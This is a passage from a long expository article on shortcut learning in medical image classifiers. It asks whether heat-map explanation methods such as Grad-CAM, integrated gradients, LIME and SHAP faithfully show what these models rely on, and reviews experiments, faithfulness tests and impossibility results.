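DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that show left and right, arrows drawn on the films, and the edges of the image. To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive film and a negative one. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, which typically had much less effect. This was a single pair of films, but it shows why an intervention is stronger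 evidence than a heat map alone, which could only suggest that the letters affected the model's output.

### A source tag and some snow

The best-known case outside medicine involves photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the small patterns in an image. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. Both models classified horses accurately. The neural network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, but the older model's often marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

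Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from car to horse. Researchers had used the image collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. The test pictures had the tags too, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

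The demonstration is evidence that an explanation can make people distrust a bad model. It is weaker evidence that explanations find hidden faults, since nearly half of the students had thought of snow without seeing an explanation. The horse pictures and the X-rays show that such faults can arise by accident, but the demonstration does not measure how often they do.

### Newer models and patient groups

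Most of these cases are several years old, but newer networks can fail in the same way. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that shortcut learning is not confined to COVID-19 or to certain architectures, and that adding data does not necessarily help. In the two-hospital example, if each hospital sent ten times as many films, the disease rates would still be 30 and 2 per cent, and the marker would be just as useful for predicting disease.

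Pretraining does not reliably prevent shortcuts either. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks both started from weights learned on a large collection of ordinary photographs and still learned shortcuts. A model pretrained on millions of medical images might represent lungs better, but it might also represent scanners and markers better, and the final training on disease labels would still reward the use of both. None of the experiments above tested such a model, so they don't show how much this kind of pretraining helps.

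A patient's sex, age or skin tone can also become a shortcut. In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and that they could still do so with X-rays from other hospitals. If more men than women in the training data had the disease, a network could learn to give men higher scores. The finding shows that this shortcut was available but doesn't show that the COVID-19 models used it.

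There is still little research on whether medical imaging models are fair to different patient groups. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and counted only three core studies on this question. In one of them, a network that outlined skin lesions scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match. A gap like this is a serious problem for patients with dark skin. The network may have used skin tone as a shortcut, but the gap could also arise because the training data contained too few images of dark skin.

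The same review found that many of the studies reporting accuracy above 90 per cent had tested their models only on internal data or curated public datasets. Those models could therefore have relied on shortcuts like those Zech and colleagues found in 2018.

### Grouping heat maps

Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, and a reviewer who sees 50 ordinary maps may stop before reaching the strange one. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to make the search more systematic with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. The developer first computes a heat map for every image of a class, such as "horse". An algorithm then groups similar maps, and a person looks at a few examples from each group to judge whether the model has a good reason for its answer.

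SpRAy found four groups among the older model's maps for horse pictures. In one, the maps marked a horse and rider. In another, they marked wooden hurdles and other parts of the setting. In the remaining two, they marked the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that had looked sound on horses. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of pictures that were not square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

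This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. But the tag and the padding were relatively easy to find because each appeared in much the same place in many pictures, and heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the model. A shortcut that affects the whole image, such as its colour balance, would be much harder to find this way.

### Counterfactual images and an audit of skin-lesion classifiers

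A counterfactual image is a real image changed so that the model gives a different answer. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, explains the idea with a hiring experiment. Academics received CVs that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and were more likely to favour John, so the name must have made the difference. Ideally, an auditor would change one property of an image in the same way until the prediction flips.

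Most properties of an image are harder to change than a name in a text, so auditors use a generative model, which may alter several properties at once.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were phone apps for the general public, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and the fifth classifier was modeled on the winner of a public competition.

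For each classifier, the auditors trained a generator that takes a photograph and a target score. Training imposed three requirements on it:

- The new image has to look real. A second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to defeat it.
- The classifier has to give the new image roughly the target score.
- The generator has to be able to turn the new image back into something close to the original, which discourages needless changes.

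The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Comparing these two is safer than comparing either with the original, because any general flaw in the generator should appear in both.

Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. They judged hundreds of pairs for each classifier and type of photograph, giving thousands of responses in total.

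Much of what the dermatologists found was reassuring. The most common difference between paired images was the darkness of the lesion, and a darker lesion nearly always pushed the classifier towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or to the number of colours. But some classifiers' answers also changed with hair, brown spots and texture in the surrounding skin, or with a pink tint across the whole image. For the competition model, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42 per cent of pairs.

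The auditors tested the pink tint separately, since software can change an image's colour and nothing else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs and ran all five classifiers again. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. A change of lighting or camera could therefore change the advice a patient receives. Heat maps would probably have missed this effect, because they highlight regions of an image and a tint covers all of it.

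Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, as opposed to those taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. It pushed all five classifiers towards a melanoma prediction. The effect was most prominent in the competition model, which had been trained only on images of light skin. This might be a demographic shortcut, but the generator could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the auditors could not tell which of the two the classifier responded to.

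The method has other limits. Dermatologists can only report differences they notice and can describe, so they may not record a pattern that affects the network's output but means nothing to people. The frequency of a difference also does not measure how strongly it affects the score. Training is slow too, since each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

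Generators have improved since then. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish generated images of the retina from real ones. Realistic images are easier to study, but realism meets only the first of the three requirements. A convincing image can still contain a change that had no effect on the classifier.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

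In the wolf demonstration, the researchers knew what they wanted people to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help a developer who receives an unfamiliar model and doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers planted shortcuts in three sets of images: hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur in the background. Each appeared only on training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

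The researchers also checked that the planted shortcuts worked. They took images that a network had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and counted how many moved to the planted class. A network counted as faulty if more than 85 per cent moved, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for any of the shortcuts. They therefore knew for certain what the network relied on, which auditors of real systems do not.

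They then compared heat maps from four methods using a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1 and two random images a score close to 0. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps marked it, and scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But a normal network ignored the tag, and its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that a normal network was faulty.

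X-rays without the tag are a harder case, since a developer who doesn't suspect the tag may not choose images that contain it. On these X-rays, the faulty network's maps differed from a normal network's for three of the four methods, with similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. This seems right in practice, because a developer has no normal version of the network to compare with, and a map cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. The blur was difficult to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

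They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge a faulty dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were first warned about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, those who saw no explanation gave the classifier a median rating of 4, while those who saw heat maps, concept scores or influential training images gave it a 3. The explanations made people more hesitant, but no group clearly rejected the classifier. Among those who were warned, only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a named property, so someone has to name the shortcut before the method can test for it.

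Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often present in the explanations even if people cannot see it. They used a classifier instead of a human judge. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes, then trained the classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. They tested it on networks it had not seen. When the shortcut was a small square, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time using heat maps and 89 per cent using influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did well even on many images that did not contain the square.

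This weakens the claim that the explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut. It is much less useful to a developer, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of faulty networks with that same shortcut, and anyone who could supply those examples would already know what to look for. If a classifier trained on many kinds of shortcut could recognize a new one, the result might still lead to better tools, but the experiment did not test that.

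Another approach is to check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive films in a collection from the negative ones, a model trained on that collection could use the property as a shortcut. The test found that both sharpness and contrast were available as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 films, but found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test doesn't require explaining a model, but it covers only properties that somebody has thought of.

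SpRAy's success with the padding is consistent with the results of Adebayo and colleagues. Lapuschkin and colleagues had thousands of images in which the shortcut was present and visible, and an algorithm that drew attention to an odd group. A radiologist looking at the heat map for a single film has neither advantage. In 2018, Adebayo and a partly different team had examined the more basic question of whether a heat map depends on the trained network at all by randomizing networks' weights.

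### What external test data would have caught

Testing on data from elsewhere would have revealed a problem in most of these cases. The pneumonia network's AUC fell in Indiana, and the COVID-19 model lost half its performance in Spain. All five skin-lesion classifiers did poorly on 282 photographs that none of them had been trained on. The horse classifier would probably have done worse on pictures without source tags, though new pictures from the same website might have had the tags too.

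An external test can reveal a failure without anyone having a theory about what went wrong, which is a great advantage over searching for one shortcut at a time. But a low score does not identify the cause. The 282 skin photographs included more varied skin tones, rare conditions and probably more difficult lesions than the training data, and any of these could explain the poor results. The audit gave the developers specific things to investigate, such as colour balance. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the most convincing explanation came from changing the disease rates in the training data, and heat maps played only a minor part.

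External tests can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Suppose a hospital takes portable films of 80 per cent of its patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without. A model that recognizes only the type of scanner would have an AUC of 0.80 there, and about the same at any hospital with similar practices. It would pass the external test but give the radiologist no new information, since the radiologist already knows which patients were too ill to move.

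A chest tube is a more dangerous example. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, so tubes are common on X-rays that show the condition. A model that relies on the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss the condition in patients who have not yet received treatment.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude from cases like these that external testing is not enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The cases justify the first conclusion, which supports the premise that accuracy does not show what a model relies on, although good results at many hospitals do rule out shortcuts peculiar to one of them. They do not fully justify the second, because there are other ways to check a model. A developer who suspects that it relies on chest tubes can test it on patients without them, and a clinical trial can measure whether patients benefit, whatever the model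 relies on. Explanations can help the developer to suspect the tubes, provided that somebody examines enough explanations and then tests the suspicion by changing the image.

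## How heat maps are computed and whether they are faithful

The second premise of the argument for transparency is that an explanation can faithfully show what a model relies on. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map. Most methods compute the map from the network's gradients, from its final feature maps, or by covering parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. These three approaches measure different things, so two maps of the same prediction can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

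### Gradients

The plain gradient map shows the gradient of the class score S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂x. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network and requires access to the weights. The maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each activation function during the backward pass, which makes the map sharper.

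A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a score depends on the brightness v of one hazy patch as S = min(v, 1), so it rises until v reaches 1 and then stays level. At v = 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the haze would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline image x̄, often entirely black, and averaging the gradient over all the blends between the baseline and the real image:

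IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, so the patch's value is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

The baseline is the weak point of integrated gradients. The factor (x − x̄) is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero attribution, even if the network relies on it. Air that has leaked around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so the method would give very little weight to the area a radiologist would examine first.

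### Grad-CAM by hand

Class activation methods work with the network's final feature maps instead of its pixels. The original version, CAM, required a network that averages each final map before classifying. Grad-CAM removed that restriction, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as the reason it became standard. It needs access to the final feature maps and their gradients, and it works as follows:

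1. Run the image through the network and keep the final feature maps, A¹, A² and so on.
2. Compute how the class score y would change with each cell of each map.
3. Average those gradients over the Z cells of a map to get one weight for it: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ, summed over the cells.
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero, which is written ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

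Suppose a tiny network has two final feature maps, each two cells by two:

A¹ = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and A² = [[0, 3], [1, 0]]

The first has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of −0.2, so the second feature counts against the class. The weighted sum is

0.5A¹ − 0.2A² = [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1.0]]

and setting the negatives to zero leaves [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]]. A radiologist would see a strong glow at the lower right and a fainter one at the upper left. The upper right cell held more evidence against the class than the upper left held for it, but it now looks the same as a cell with no evidence at all.

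In a network that averages its final maps, as CheXNet does, the class score is the sum of the four signed numbers plus the constant b. Here the sum is 0.7, which the sigmoid function turns into an output of 0.67 if b is zero. If the second feature map had been blank, the sum would have been 1.5 and the output 0.82, but the heat map would have been the same.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that for such networks the class activation map is the class score rearranged. The signed version is therefore necessarily faithful to the network's last step. For the same reason, it is not independent evidence that the score is right. It also does not explain how the hundred or so earlier layers produced the feature maps.

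It is also coarse. CheXNet's final maps are seven cells by seven, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square of the shrunken X-ray, and its value can depend on pixels well outside that square. For networks with a more complicated final stage, the arithmetic no longer holds exactly. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-CAM as a heuristic without solid theoretical backing. The variant Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own weight, which helps when an image contains several lesions.

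### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods are model-agnostic, because they only query the model. The simplest is occlusion, which scores a region R by the drop in output when something covers it:

importance(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

RISE uses thousands of random masks M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which hides some pixels and leaves others visible. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

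importance(p) = Σ f(x with mask Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p) / Σ Mᵢ(p)

where Mᵢ(p) is 1 if the mask shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it.

Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose both lungs are hazy, and a model gives a score of 0.9 if at least one lung is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either lung alone leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero. SHAP averages each region's effect on the score over the orders in which the regions could be uncovered. Each lung raises the score by 0.8 if it is uncovered first and by nothing if it is uncovered second, so each receives an importance of 0.4.

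LIME fits a linear model to the scores. If all four combinations of covered and uncovered lungs have equal weight, the model also gives 0.4 to each lung, but it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 when both are visible. The radiologist cannot tell from any of these numbers that one lung would have been enough.

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) found that LIME gave only weak maps for tissue that was entirely tumour, because covering any one part left plenty of tumour in view. Covered images also look unlike anything in the training data, so a black square on a lung may lower the score regardless of what it covers.

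| Method | Access needed | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | weights | effect of a tiny change in each pixel | larger changes |
| Integrated gradients | weights | each pixel's share of the difference from a baseline | pixels that match the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | final feature maps and their gradients | cells that raise the score | evidence against the class, fine detail, earlier layers |
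| Occlusion, RISE | queries only | scores when parts of the image are hidden | how regions substitute for one another |
| LIME, SHAP | queries only, in their general versions | a region's contribution across many combinations | which combinations matter |

### Randomizing the network

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained networks, including one that classifies photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

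Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when no learned weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without any training. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the object, but it cannot help anyone find a fault in the network.

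Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognizable after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost at once. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies by the pixel values. On a handwritten digit with a black background, for example, any network would give zero outside the digit, so the digit's shape shows through. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), looking back on these experiments, counts only two methods that fully passed.

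In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95 per cent of them but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Chapagai and colleagues ran the weight test on two chest X-ray models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM passed on both. After they randomized the final layer, the average correlation with the original maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but this result does not show whether they represent it correctly.

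### Deleting and inserting the marked pixels

Deletion tests check the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Software covers the highest-ranked pixels first, then the next, and records the score after each of K steps. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop:

AOPC = (1/K) Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

where xₖ is the image after k steps. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 as three regions disappear. The drops are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 0.6. If a second map ranks the same regions in an order that gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, its AOPC is only 0.37. Insertion tests work in reverse: they start from a blurred image and reveal the top-ranked pixels first, and a good map makes the score rise quickly.

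da Silva used both tests in a comparison of explanations for cancer pathology, published in June 2026. Three networks learned to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, from a collection of 220,026 small images of tissue. The study also compared the maps with outlines by pathologists on 2,847 of the images. The measure of agreement was intersection over union, or IoU: the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1.

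| Method | AOPC, average of three networks | IoU, best network | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.46 | 14.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways of dividing the image | 0.53 | 0.49 | 31.7 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.49 | 0.44 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

SHAP came first for faithfulness and Grad-CAM++ for agreement with pathologists, so the ranking depends on the test. However, Grad-CAM++'s lead over SHAP in the table for agreement with pathologists was not statistically significant. SHAP may also have had an advantage in the deletion test used to measure faithfulness, because both define a pixel's importance by how the model's output changes when the pixel is replaced.

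Networks that classified better tended to have maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81. da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned medically relevant features. The correlation covers fifteen combinations of method and network but only three networks, so one unusual network could account for much of it.

Deletion tests share the weakness of occlusion, because the half-covered images are unlike those the network was trained on. A procedure called Remove and Retrain avoids this by training a new network on the covered images. If accuracy hardly falls, the covered pixels were not needed. But this result describes the new network, which may have learned to use different pixels from the original. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add that people often need explanations for models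 they cannot access and so cannot retrain.

These tests are still far from routine. Pathологists' software often analyses a whole slide by combining thousands of small images, and researchers widely use heat maps to validate the models behind it. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone has investigated whether those maps are valid.

### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

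The best-known evaluation in radiology, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), measures how well heat maps agree with experts. It tested seven methods on ten findings, using groups of 30 networks with combined predictions. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others did so independently to show how closely experts agree with one another.

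Grad-CAM did best of the seven overall, but its IoU was on average 26.6 per cent worse than that of the second group of radiologists. It was also 29.4 per cent worse on the hit rate, a more lenient measure that counts how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent, and Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. It had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where air spaces in the lung have filled with fluid or other material.

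Comparing a heat map with an expert's outline of the object doesn't directly measure faithfulness. For example, one horse classifier relied on a source tag in the image. A faithful map of that classifier would mark the tag instead of the horse, so it would score zero against the expert's outline. A method that always traced the horse would score well, even though its map would be unfaithful.

The networks detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. The networks might have used something that accompanies devices, or Grad-CAM might have marked the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which.

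Researchers still take a heat map's agreement with expert knowledge as evidence that the model relied on the highlighted regions. *ViTCNN*, a study of models for cervical and breast cancer, had an expert check a subset of its maps. The study concludes that the model bases its decisions on clinically meaningful regions because these maps matched known signs of disease. The check supports only the plausibility of the maps the expert reviewed, not their faithfulness to the model.

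Agreement scores also vary so much between studies that they reveal little about a method by itself. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an IoU of 0.72 for Grad-CAM, while *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* lists 0.027, drawn from earlier medical studies. Studies can differ in the lesions, the networks and the way they turn a map into an outline.

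Part of a heat map's overlap score may come from anatomy. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map can overlap it without responding to the particular X-ray. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) controls for this by moving a copy of the predicted box elsewhere and checking whether the original scores better. Radiologists' boxes outscored their moved copies for at least half of the findings in each comparison, while boxes derived from heat maps did so for only a minority.

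Saporta and colleagues and da Silva measured agreement only where the model was right, but a supervisor needs the map most when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this case by applying two networks trained on NIH films to films from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a film showed a given finding, and 47 to 66 per cent of its positive calls were wrong, depending on the network and site. On the Stanford films, the hottest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5 per cent of findings, compared with 88.8 per cent for points that other radiologists chose.

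To test whether the maps could be used to detect errors, the researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They then calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a correct positive call has a more concentrated map than a wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. For the convolutional network, it was 0.48 on NIH films, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence was a better predictor at all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

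Adding the heat maps to a detector that already used confidence never improved it noticeably, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Among calls with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong on NIH films but less likely to be wrong in Hanoi.

The measure is crude. Nearly all of the convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest to some degree, while a radiologist can compare a map with a particular patch of lung. Maps could therefore still be useful to a reader, but the study undermines the common assumption that a model is probably correct if it focuses on the right part of the body.

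### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured how closely methods agree when explaining the same prediction. For photographs, they divided each image into regions and found that LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Methods that score single pixels agreed far less. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so one ranking gives almost no information about the other.

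The second figure probably overstates the practical problem, because a correlation over every pixel depends heavily on the order of thousands of pixels that hardly matter, and a viewer sees only the brightest areas. But the methods also disagree on coarser measures. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on how strongly the convolutional network's evidence was concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45).

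*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) attributes the disagreement between methods partly to the fact that a model's decision generally has no "true internal reason". The example of the two hazy lungs supports a narrower claim. What the model does in each of the four cases is a matter of fact, but there is no single correct number for the left lung, so occlusion can give 0 and SHAP 0.4 without either being wrong.

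Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often met conflicting explanations. In a separate exercise with pairs of such explanations, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do in 86 per cent of responses. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, and the exercise used tabular data about criminal defendants, so these findings are only indirect evidence about hospitals. A supplier with conflicting heat maps could choose whichever looked most reassuring.

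Some researchers try to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods as a training objective for the model. da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions marked by at least two of three methods. Agreement between very different methods is some evidence that a region matters. But guided backpropagation and an edge detector also produce similar pictures, and neither depends on what the network has learned.

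### Impossibility results

Mathematical results put limits on what some of these methods can achieve. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, for example whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- The method is complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's value is the one it would receive on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
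- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight segments. Neural networks of moderate size are.

The conclusion concerns any rule for choosing between two possible behaviours from the method's output alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the first and the second behaviour is the true one. Then

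sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1.

Suppose an image has one pixel, with a baseline brightness of 0 and an actual brightness of 0.6. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 at a brightness of 0.6 and keeps rising. Model B's score also starts at 0, but it peaks at 0.7 at a brightness of 0.4, falls to 0.5 at 0.6 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the method to assign the pixel a value of 0.5 in both models. Brightening the pixel slightly would raise A's score and lower B's, but a reader can't tell from the value of 0.5 which model produced it.

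The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three public collections of small images and changed single pixels to see how the score changed. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effect about as well as guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is a severe test, because changing one pixel rarely affects a score much and people read heat maps by region. A map could still be better than chance at finding an important area.

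*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels do, no method can rank every pair of features both faithfully and stably. This is because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features. If one relies mostly on pixel A and the other mostly on pixel B, a faithful ranking has to put A first for one network and B first for the other, while a stable ranking has to give the same order for both.

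Stability across networks may not matter to a hospital while it uses one fixed network, but it does when the supplier retrains the model, because the heat maps for the same patients can change even if the new version is just as accurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would identify more than 90 per cent of the models that respond to it, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too steeply. Running that many queries for one patient would be slow, but it is feasible for a developer who already suspects that the model responds to the watermark.

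### Better baselines, other networks and narrower claims

Defenders of heat maps can reply that many failures come from using a method badly. A black image is a poor baseline for an X-ray. A collection of healthy films would be more useful because the map would then show why a film scores higher than a normal one. da Silva similarly gave SHAP 200 images of tumour-free tissue for comparison. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the choice of baseline affected how well integrated gradients performed, but that choosing the right one in advance requires knowing a good deal about the model and the data.

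Another reason for Grad-CAM's poor results on vision transformers may be that it was designed for convolutional networks. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and in each layer every patch takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through all the layers to estimate how much each original patch contributes to the output. It gives the same map for an image whichever diagnosis is being explained, so a later method by Chefer and colleagues adds gradients for the specific diagnosis.

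Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of collapsed lungs in which attention-based maps matched the abnormal areas better than Grad-CAM maps did and received higher ratings from physicians. These results are encouraging, but both concern plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Another approach is to change how the network learns. Arrighi and colleagues compared ordinary training with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in the network's internal representation and pushes other images apart. On two collections of everyday photographs, the contrastive networks' Grad-CAM maps were more faithful and changed less when the researchers slightly altered the image. Whether the maps agreed better with human outlines was unclear, so a person looking at a map may not be able to see that it is more faithful. The maps also differed less between classes, which would be a drawback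 for a radiologist trying to tell pneumonia from fluid caused by heart failure.

The most defensible response to doubts about heat maps is to claim less for them. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of a chest X-ray model, presents Grad-CAM as a rough indication of location and warns against reading it as the outline of a lesion. When clinicians reviewed 100 of its maps from correct predictions, they still saw attention to artefacts in 9.

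An even narrower statement is "Covering this area with grey lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.40", which anyone with access to the model can check. The second premise holds for statements like this, but not for the usual reading of a heat map, that the model recognized disease in the coloured area.

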